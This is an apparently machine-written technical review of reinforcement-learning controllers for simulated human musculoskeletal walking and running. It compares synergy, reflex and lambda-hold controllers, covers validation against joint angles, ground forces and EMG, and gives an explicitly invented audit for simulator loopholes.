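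Both policies walked stably at 0.7 to 1.8 m/s on level ground, although the target speed in training never exceeded 1.6 m/s. They also walked at 1.2 m/s on slopes of 5 degrees up and down, after training on slopes of up to 6 degrees. The policy with separate muscle commands learned sooner and earned a higher reward, but its gait was less like human walking. Its error was more than three times the typical difference between two people in 23 combinations of measured quantity and gait phase, compared with 7 for the policy with synergies. The error was more than five times that difference in 7 combinations with separate commands and in none with synergies. The largest joint-angle error with separate commands was in the knee during swing, at eight times the difference between people. The hip angle error was somewhat larger with synergies.

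Separate commands can reproduce any pattern that the synergies allow, so their higher reward is unsurprising. This means that the reward favoured gaits that people do not use, and that the synergies, which came from human data, excluded some of them. The synergies also depend on an assumption about effort, because the researchers estimated the muscle activity by minimising squared commands.

Synergies can also come from the simulated body. DynSyn, one of the methods in MSK-Bench, groups muscles by how they respond to random perturbations and uses no human recordings. It succeeded in 81% of attempts at locomotion tasks, against 41% for DEP-RL. On tasks that involve objects or difficult terrain, such as stairs and doors, DynSyn succeeded in 31% of attempts against 51% for DEP-RL, and it never succeeded at 6 of the 22 tasks, whereas DEP-RL succeeded at least sometimes in all of them. In a separate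 MSK-Bench test that compressed the 416 commands, performance improved with 128 commands but dropped with 64 or fewer, so a set that is too small can exclude movements the task needs.

### Adjusting reflexes

A reflex controller computes each excitation from delayed signals about muscle length, speed and force, and from the tilt of the trunk. Some reflexes change in strength between stance and swing, while others stay the same throughout the gait cycle. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion*, from September 2026, starts with such a controller for a two-dimensional body with 18 muscles and lets a policy adjust four of its parameters:

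p = p₀ (1 + 0.5 a)

Here p₀ is the original value of a parameter and a is the policy's output. An output of zero leaves the reflex unchanged. The four parameters set how strongly the hamstrings respond to stretch in swing, the length at which the hip flexors start to respond in stance, and how strongly the soleus and the vasti respond to force.

The researchers compared this policy with two that commanded all 18 muscles, one of them trained with DEP-RL. Each cell in the table gives the score for joint angles, then the score for vertical ground force. A score of 100 means the average curve stayed within the human range throughout the gait cycle.

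| Target speed | Direct commands | DEP-RL | Adjusted reflexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 39 / 36 | 44 / 40 | 81 / 77 |
| 1.0 m/s | 82 / 28 | 59 / 0 | 91 / 90 |
| 1.2 m/s | 76 / 22 | 41 / 0 | 92 / 89 |

The reflexes helped most with ground forces. With direct commands, a gait could have plausible joint angles at 1.0 m/s and still produce ground forces unlike a person's. However, the reflex controller could already walk before the policy changed anything, so this experiment provides little evidence about how a policy can discover walking. The published reward may also favour the reflex policy because it divides the penalty for active muscles by the number of commands. If the researchers used the same formula for both policies, the penalty is 4.5 times as heavy for a policy with four commands as for one with 18.

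The reflex policy also adapted to a weaker body without further training. With the soleus at 83% strength, it slowed from 1.20 to 0.95 m/s and kept walking for the full 25 seconds. The original reflex controller, which has fixed parameters, fell within 1.5 seconds when the soleus lost only 3% of its strength. That controller is an easy baseline to beat, and the researchers did not report how the policies with direct commands performed with weakened muscles.

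### Lambda-hold control

Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026), in *Lambda-Hold Control*, published in August, let the policy command a threshold length for each muscle. The idea comes from the physiologist Anatol Feldman, who proposed that the nervous system controls movement by setting the lengths at which muscles begin to resist stretch. A simulated stretch reflex turns the threshold λ into an excitation:

e = 50 (ℓ − λ) + 0.1 · max(0, v), limited to between 0 and 1

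Here ℓ is the muscle's length in optimal fibre lengths, and v is the speed at which it lengthens, in optimal fibre lengths per second. The policy can set λ anywhere from 0.6 to 1.2. If λ is 1.00, a muscle holding still receives no excitation at a length of 0.98, an excitation of 0.5 at 1.01, and full excitation at 1.02. If the muscle at 1.01 is lengthening at one fibre length per second, its excitation rises to 0.6. For fibres 10 cm long, a stretch of 2 mm takes a muscle from no excitation to full excitation.

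The formula treats every muscle separately, but the skeleton links them. When a joint turns, the muscles on one side lengthen together and the reflex excites them together, so random changes to the thresholds produce coordinated movement. This coordination changes with posture, whereas a fixed synergy matrix imposes the same coordination in every posture.

The policy updates the thresholds eight times per stride, once at each of the four foot strikes and lift-offs and once between each pair of successive events. Between updates the thresholds stay constant while the reflex keeps adjusting the excitations. For a stride of 0.7 seconds, a policy that commands 90 muscles every 10 ms outputs 6,300 numbers, whereas lambda-hold outputs 720. When the researchers tried updates at fixed time intervals, the stride duration settled at multiples of the interval, which kept the policy from setting the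 stride's timing freely.

The reward depended only on speed:

r = exp(vₓ) · exp(−(v_z / 0.1)²)

where vₓ is the forward speed and v_z the sideways speed in m/s. It had no terms for effort, posture, pain or joint limits. An episode ended if the centre of mass dropped below 0.5 m or the head below 0.9 m, so the body at least had to stay up.

### The same muscles with five controllers

Lee and colleagues used this reward to train five controllers in Hyfydy on the same 90-muscle body with compliant tendons. They trained each controller for the same number of simulated steps with five random seeds.

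| Controller | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct excitations, plain RL | One or two steps, a hard backward kick, then a dive to the ground |
| Synergies taken from lambda-hold's best runs | A similar dive |
| Direct excitations, held between the same updates as lambda-hold | About ten times the return of plain RL, but less than a tenth of lambda-hold's |
| DEP-RL | 2.6 m/s, with the trunk far forward and a markedly asymmetric gait |
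| Lambda-hold | 4.7 m/s, with alternating legs and well-bent swing legs |

This is the cleanest available test of whether muscles alone exclude bad gaits, and they did not. All five bodies had the same activation lag, force-velocity curve and tendons, yet one dived and another lurched along with its trunk tipped forward. The muscles did limit top speed. Lambda-hold's sprint reached 4.7 m/s, which is slower than elite marathon pace, but it rose to about 6.5 m/s when the researchers gradually doubled the maximum shortening speed of every muscle.

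The comparison with held excitations isolates the effect of the stretch reflex, because the two controllers shared a learning algorithm and update times. Holding the commands helped, but most of the gain came from the reflex. However, the return exaggerates the difference because the reward is exponential in speed, so running 2.3 m/s faster multiplies the reward per step by ten. The comparison with DEP-RL is less controlled, since that method used a different learning algorithm, a larger network and mostly default settings. The synergy result does not contradict the March 2026 study, which trained walking with a reward that included effort and joint limits.

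Measurements of exploration support the researchers' explanation. The researchers divided the possible combinations of joint speeds into a grid and counted the cells that each body visited during training. Bodies trained with lambda-hold visited about two and a half times as many cells as those trained with DEP-RL and seven times as many as those trained with plain RL.

The resulting run had a single peak in vertical ground force, similar in size to that of human running, but the swinging knee bent less, to 85 degrees at 2.5 m/s compared with 93 in people. People bend the knee further as they speed up, to 117 degrees at 4.5 m/s, but the simulated runner did not. Its hip flexors were fully active during swing but shortened so fast that they produced only a quarter to a third of their isometric force. The body also had no arms to balance the legs.

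Simulated muscle activity matched recorded EMG only moderately, with a mean correlation of 0.42 over 11 muscles. Correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.87 for the calf muscles, but were 0.00 for one of the vasti and −0.44 for the muscle at the front of the shin. Nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary activity, and the simulated body kept several muscles active late in swing, when human runners relax them.

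Late in training, the policy also repeatedly lost the ability to run fast, fell, and relearned it. Lee and colleagues attribute this to learning both to accelerate from a standstill and to run fast in the same episode. Starting some episodes from states the policy had already reached in its best runs removed the problem.

### Structure as a prior

The control structure made the difference in this experiment, but the designer had supplied it. A simulation with a short reward can still contain many assumptions, because they can also enter through the controller.

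| Controller | What the policy commands | What the designer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct excitations | Every muscle at every step | Nothing |
| DEP-RL | Every muscle at every step | An exploration rule, used only in training |
| Synergies (March 2026) | 30 numbers for 90 muscles | Muscle groups from one man's walk |
| Adjusted reflexes | 4 numbers for 18 muscles | A reflex controller that already walks |
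| Lambda-hold | 90 thresholds, eight times per stride | A reflex law, its two gains and the update times |

Lambda-hold's assumptions are fairly general, since the same reflex applies to all 90 muscles and none of its parameters come from recorded running. But its update times assume a repeating gait with clear foot contacts, and Lee and colleagues leave open how to time updates for other movements. The reflex formula also has no delay, whereas a real stretch reflex in the leg takes roughly 30 to 50 ms, so the simulated runner may be steadier than a person with the same reflexes.

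Comparing the rewards earned with and without a structure helps show what the structure contributes. Lambda-hold earned far more than plain RL under the same reward, so plain RL's dive was a poor local optimum and the structure helped the search. In the synergy study, the structured policy earned less, so the structure excluded gaits that would have earned more. This second result suggests that the reward or the body model is missing something, because a better search would make the gait less human.

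Lambda-hold could still belong partly to the second case, because a policy with direct commands might find a faster and stranger run if it could explore well enough. A modeller could test this by training such a policy to copy the lambda-hold run, then continuing with the speed reward alone. If the gait stays human-like as it gets faster, the muscles and the reward are enough to sustain it once the search has found it. If it becomes odd, the reflex was keeping it human-like. Lee and colleagues do not report this test.

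The intended use determines which assumptions are acceptable. Synergies from a healthy walker are convenient for animating a character. But if they are used to predict how someone walks after a stroke, they impose coordination that the stroke may have damaged, and the simulation would probably predict too healthy a gait.

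## Validating the gait against human data

A simulated gait can earn a high reward and look natural on video without matching human gait. *Reliability and Minimal Detectable Change Values for Predictions of Knee Forces* distinguishes verification, which tests whether the software solves the model's equations correctly, from validation, which tests how well the model represents the real system for its intended use. A gait that gains energy from integration errors fails verification even if its joint angles match a person's, so a modeller needs to check the simulation itself as well as compare the gait with human data.

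Published simulations are compared with experimental data on movement more often than on forces, muscle activity or metabolic cost. Denayer and colleagues found that 81% of papers compared their simulations with experimental data. Of these, 92% used joint angles or speeds, 59% ground reaction forces, 57% EMG, 34% joint torques and 12% metabolic cost. Half of these papers overlaid the curves without quantifying the agreement. Of those that used EMG, 19% quantified that comparison.

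### Six checks in order

The reference values in the table are approximate and apply to healthy adults walking on level ground at about 1.2 to 1.4 m/s.

| Check | Measure | Human reference | Fault behind a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | Error in degrees and correlation, for each joint | Knee bends 15–20° after landing and about 60° in swing; people differ by about 5° | Cost that favours straight or crouched legs; foot model too simple |
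| Ground forces | Peaks, and average over a stride | Two vertical peaks of 1.0–1.2 body weights; braking and push-off of about 0.2 each | Hard landings, poor contact model, hidden external force |
| Joint torques | Peak per kilogram, split into muscles, joint stops and motors | Ankle about 1.3–1.6 N·m/kg at push-off | Joint stops or ideal motors carrying load |
| Muscle activity | Level, shape and timing against EMG | Agreement between one person and another | Co-contraction, silent muscles |
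| Metabolic power | Cost of transport | 3.0–3.5 J/kg/m | Wasted work, or work that the energy model makes too cheap |
| New speeds and slopes | Change in all of the above | Switch to running at 1.9–2.2 m/s; more power uphill | Weights that fit only the tuning condition |

Joint angles and ground forces come first because together they determine the joint torques. If either is wrong, the later checks have little meaning. The ground forces also allow a quick version of the earlier test for hidden forces, without human data. Over a stride at steady speed, the vertical force must average one body weight and the horizontal force must average zero.

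Denayer and colleagues report that predictive simulations match human data least well for the ankle angle and the horizontal forces, while simulated vertical forces often correlate with human ones above 0.97. A paper that reports only the hip, the knee and the vertical force therefore omits the quantities that are hardest to match.

Combining joints into one score can hide the same weakness. Ahmad, Borden and Tucker (2026), in *Beyond Kinematics*, trained two imitation systems on the same 140 seconds of one person's walking. One ran in Hyfydy, and the other was MuscleMimic, the MuJoCo system of Li, Wang and colleagues. On a two-dimensional MuscleMimic body, the ankle angle had a correlation of −0.07 with the person's, but the correlation pooled over hip, knee and ankle was 0.76. The pooled correlation was probably high because the model bent its knees more than its ankles, which happens in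 nearly any walk.

Human joint torques are a less reliable reference than joint angles because researchers calculate them from recorded movement and ground forces. The calculated torque also includes any torque from the ligaments. A simulation can log muscle and ligament torques separately, which helps find a knee that rests on its joint limit.

Comparing simulated and measured changes in metabolic power between conditions is a better test than comparing their values in level walking, where errors can cancel out, as in the benchmark by Afschrift and colleagues.

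### What a correlation leaves out

As with co-contraction, a correlation ignores any constant offset or scale factor between two curves. Many papers divide each curve by its own peak before comparing them, which also removes differences in size from the activation error.

The table shows an invented example with four moments of a gait cycle. The error is the root mean squared difference from the human values.

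| Muscle | Activation at four moments | Correlation | Error after dividing by the peak | Error in activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Simulation A, three times too active | 0.15, 0.30, 0.90, 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Simulation B, right size but late | 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

Simulation A scores perfectly on the first two measures but uses nine times the squared activation. Simulation B scores very poorly on both, even though its effort is exactly right and its only error is in timing.

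Error and correlation can also favor different models in real results. Ahmad and colleagues tested a Hyfydy body with and without scaling its skeleton to the person they had recorded. For the vastus lateralis, the scaled body had a smaller error than the unscaled one (0.077 against 0.169) but a lower correlation (−0.01 against 0.61).

An incomplete muscle model can still closely match human data on peak-normalised curves. When *RLMuscle* trained activations to follow EMG, the share of the gait cycle they spent within one standard deviation of the human average rose from 20% to 91%. Its muscles had rigid tendons and no force-velocity curve, so their force did not fall as the fibres shortened faster. The comparison also covered only the shape and timing of the activity.

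A modeller should report the level, shape and timing of muscle activation separately. Comparing levels requires EMG divided by its value in a maximum voluntary contraction. Shape is measured by the correlation with no time shift, and timing by the shift that gives the highest correlation.

### Choosing the policy before seeing the score

A policy's resemblance to human walking fluctuates during training, so reporting the best saved version inflates the score. Suppose resemblance averages 60% and varies randomly between saved versions, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 10 independent versions would then score about 68% on average, and the best of 100 about 73%, even though the policy had not improved. Versions from one run are similar to each other, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it is largest for methods whose results vary most.

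The walking scores of Schumacher and colleagues also have this bias, because each comes from the most human-like policy of ten runs. A fairer procedure is to choose the policy by its training reward, or by how well it matches one group of people, and then score it against another group.

In the same way, tuning decisions can make a method look better than it is. He and colleagues had made every choice in their training recipe using one set of 108 held-out recordings. To check the effect, they held out another 108 recordings drawn at random from the training set, retrained on the remaining 864 and evaluated the method on both sets. The normalised return was 0.940 on the old set and 0.943 on the new one, so the earlier choices had not inflated the result.

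However, both sets came from the same motion collection. When He and colleagues tested a policy trained on that collection with recordings from a different one, it failed on every recording after about 1.2 seconds. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar limit with speed. Their recordings included walking above 2.0 m/s, but none of their policies reached the fastest speeds.

### Right movement, wrong muscles

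MuscleMimic (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) compared the walk of its 416-muscle body with two sets of human recordings at 1.2 m/s. The joint angles correlated at 0.90 on average with both sets, and the joint torques at 0.79 with the one set that included them. In running at 1.8 m/s, the joint angles correlated at 0.81.

Simulated muscle activity matched the human data much less closely. The researchers compared eight muscles of the right leg with EMG from people walking. The correlation ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 across independently trained policies, which differed in their random seeds and in how the reward weighed accurate movement against energy use.

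For comparison, Li and colleagues used static optimisation, a standard method in biomechanics that calculates the joint torques from a recorded movement and then finds the lowest-effort muscle activations that produce them at each moment. Static optimisation agreed with EMG about as well as MuscleMimic did. They also compared the people with each other, which gives a rough ceiling on agreement, and MuscleMimic came close to that ceiling only in the best cases.

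The earlier KINESIS system moves a MuJoCo body whose legs have 80 muscles. Simos, Chiappa and Mathis (2025), in *Reinforcement learning-based motion imitation for physiologically plausible musculoskeletal motor control*, trained it on 1.9 hours of recorded walking, turning and running. They compared its muscle activity with EMG from nine leg muscles in nine people. KINESIS agreed better with all nine than did DEP-RL and DynSyn, two controllers trained without recordings, whose correlation with the EMG was at or below zero for many of the people. The statistical test covered differences between people, not between training runs, and MuscleMimic's wide range suggests that another run could score quite differently.

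| Source of the muscle pattern | Average correlation with EMG |
|---|---|
| MuscleMimic, its developers' test | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| KINESIS, as MuscleMimic's developers summarise it | About 0 to 0.45 |
| MuscleMimic's released policy, re-tested in November 2026 | About 0.1 on one dataset, about 0 on another |
| MuscleMimic, two-dimensional body, one person | 0.11 |
| Hyfydy imitation, two-dimensional body, one person | 0.40 |

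The rows use different muscles, people and processing, so small differences between them mean little. The November re-test by He and colleagues gave much lower figures than the developers' own. A misplaced start of the gait cycle could have lowered them, but with the same alignment, the simulated knee angle correlated with the human one at 0.90 to 0.98.

He and colleagues also found that MuscleMimic's released policy never activated the vastus lateralis or the gluteus maximus. They left these two muscles out of the average, so even the low figure is generous. Ahmad and colleagues trained a separate policy with MuscleMimic, and it activated neither of these muscles nor the gluteus medius. In people, these muscles support the knee and hip during stance. The simulated body evidently used other muscles instead, which a comparison of joint angles would not have revealed.

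Part of the mismatch comes from a delay. When He and colleagues shifted the simulated activity earlier by about 150 ms, the correlations rose to 0.30–0.55 for both MuscleMimic and their own policies. They suspect that real muscle force lags behind EMG, whereas force in MuJoCo follows activation immediately. They treat the unshifted correlations as the proper measure because they chose the shift after seeing the data. Comparing EMG with excitation instead of activation would remove a small part of the delay.

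Ahmad and colleagues favour Hyfydy for predicting muscle activity and suggest that its more realistic muscles explain the difference. Their experiment cannot confirm this because the two systems also differed in reward, learning algorithm and number of muscles. The Hyfydy system gave 80% of its reward weight to two penalties on muscle activity, and MuscleMimic had no matching terms. When Ahmad and colleagues added such penalties to MuscleMimic, the body had not taken a step after 24 hours of training.

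### What imitation fixes and what it leaves free

An imitation reward constrains posture, limb speed and foot placement to within its tolerance, which removes most of the strange gaits described in the earlier sections.

Forces are less tightly fixed. Suppose the centre of mass follows the recording but also trembles up and down by 2 mm, five times per second. The peak acceleration of this tremor is

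(2π × 5)² × 0.002 ≈ 2 m/s²

so the ground force swings by about 20% of body weight in each direction. A position error of 2 mm is tiny beside the 23 mm by which MuscleMimic's tracked points missed their targets on average. While both feet are on the ground, the movement fixes only the total force, not how the feet share it. Jammot and Özdil therefore rewarded their policies for matching measured ground forces as well.

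Muscle activity is even less constrained, including when the reward penalizes effort. He et al. added an effort penalty to the imitation reward for a body with 694 muscles. The table shows its effect on average activation, correlation with one EMG dataset and the number of failed recordings.

| Weight of the effort penalty | Average activation | Correlation with EMG | Failed recordings, of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
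| None | 0.26 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.12 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.25 | 22 |

The strong penalty removed most of the co-contraction, but the correlation hardly changed and seven times as many recordings failed. Restricting the muscle commands to synergies helped more in *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation*, which did not use imitation. When each muscle had its own command, the activity of five muscles agreed with EMG less well than people agree with each other, whereas with synergies every muscle stayed within that human range.

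A modeller can train several policies on the same recording to measure how much they can still differ. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* analyses the variation in muscle activity, joint angles and ground forces separately across 50 trained policies. If joint angles are similar across policies but muscle patterns differ, the muscle forces of any single policy are not a prediction.

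Training a policy to imitate human recordings can also help it move like a person when it later learns a task without them. Simos and colleagues took a policy trained by imitation and trained it further to reach a target position, with no recordings to follow. It succeeded in 95.4% of attempts and used sidesteps that the recordings did not contain. The same network trained from scratch succeeded in 84.3% and moved in a way the researchers describe as unlike a person. They judged the resemblance to human movement by eye.

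The policy also inherits any error in its reference. MuscleMimic processes its recordings with a body model that estimates joint positions from the skin surface of people with average proportions. Li and colleagues warn that this may smooth out the abnormal features of a patient's gait. If it does, a policy that imitates the reference perfectly would walk more normally than the patient.

### Auditing for loopholes

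An audit tests whether the gait depends on something that exists only in the simulation. It starts by rerunning the trained policy with different numerical settings.

1. Halve the time step but keep the policy's command rate the same. Compare averages over many strides, because single runs drift apart anyway. If the speed changes in proportion to the step, the value for an infinitely small step is roughly 2v(h/2) − v(h), where v(h) is the speed with time step h.
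2. Run the policy in another simulator. Li and colleagues checked their policies, trained on a graphics processor, in the standard version of MuJoCo and got consistent results. This tests the software but not the contact or muscle model, which both versions share. A different simulator tests those as well, but a policy may fall there simply because the body feels different. Continue training before drawing a conclusion.
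3. Replace rigid tendons with compliant ones and continue training. If the gait changes a lot, it depended on tendons that cannot stretch.

The second part of the audit logs five quantities over at least 50 strides: the torque of every joint stop, the peak ground force before any smoothing, the energy balance, the share of time each muscle spends above 95% activation, and the largest change in each moment arm from one step to the next. The energy that the simulator supplied by mistake during a stride is

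G = D + ΔE − W

where W is the net work of muscles and motors on the skeleton, D is the energy lost at the ground, joint dampers and joint stops, and ΔE is the change in the body's mechanical energy. G should be zero. A positive value means that the body lost or gained more energy than its actuators provided.

The following audit is invented. The 70 kg body has 80 muscles and rigid tendons, and it walks with one-second strides of 1.4 m. The simulator uses a time step of 1 ms.

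| Line | Quantity | Suspicious gait (invented) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correlation of knee angle with human average | 0.95 | Above 0.9 |
| 2 | Speed with steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 ms | 1.40, 1.33 and 1.295 m/s | No change |
| 3 | Unexplained energy G per stride | 12 J | 0 J |
| 4 | Average vertical and horizontal ground force | 1.00 and 0.00 body weights | 1 and 0 |
| 5 | Peak vertical ground force | 2.4 body weights, for 15 ms | 1.0–1.2 |
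| 6 | Torque from the knee's joint stop | Up to 38 N·m, during 45% of stance | Close to zero |
| 7 | Average activation of the vasti in early stance | 0.02 | Clearly active |
| 8 | Hip flexors above 95% activation | 31% of the stride | Almost never |
| 9 | Largest change of a moment arm in one step | 5.9 cm, in a hamstring | Below 0.02 cm |
| 10 | Cost of transport | 3.3 J/kg/m | 3.0–3.5 |

A paper would probably report *Line 1*, which looks excellent. The knee's large swing dominates the curve, so a knee that stays too straight in stance barely lowers the correlation.

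*Line 2* shows a simulator fault. Each halving of the time step halves the change in speed, from 0.07 to 0.035 m/s, so the speed is converging to about 1.26 m/s, and a tenth of the original speed comes from the time step.

*Line 3* supports the same conclusion. If the ground and joints absorb 42 J per stride, the muscles supply only 30 J of it. The next step is to log G within the stride and see whether it jumps when the foot lands.

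In *Line 4*, no hidden spring or residual force holds the body up or pushes it along, so the extra energy must enter through the contacts, the joints or the integration.

Line 5 shows a hard landing. The impact lasts only 15 time steps, so the contact is a likely source of the energy in line 3.

Lines 6 and 7 are related. Full body weight produces a torque of 38 N·m when its line of action passes 5.5 cm in front of the knee. Leaning on the joint stop reduces the load on the vasti, and the reward does not penalise it.

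*Line 8* may occur because the hip flexors are too weak, because their fibres sit at a poor length, or because the policy switches them between zero and full excitation. Comparing the hip flexors' force with their strength during swing separates the first two causes from the third. Full activation would be less suspicious in a sprint.

*Line 9* shows a fault in the model's anatomy. The hamstring's moment arm at the hip jumps from 5.1 to −0.8 cm, so its wrapping shape needs repair. The energy balance would not reveal this if the audit calculates muscle work from joint torques, because those torques already include the effect of the jump.

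*Line 10* matches people, but for the wrong reasons. If muscles had to supply the free 12 J, they would use about 48 J of metabolic energy per stride, at 4 J for each joule of positive work. That would raise the cost of transport by roughly 0.5 J/kg/m, to 3.8, and the muscles would use even more if they had to hold the knee.

Each repair should address the cause of the fault. The modeller first shortens the time step or softens the contact, and corrects the hamstring's path, because changing the reward cannot correct wrong physics. The modeller then adds penalties on the stop torque and the impact, retrains the policy, and audits it again, since the retrained policy may exploit a different loophole.
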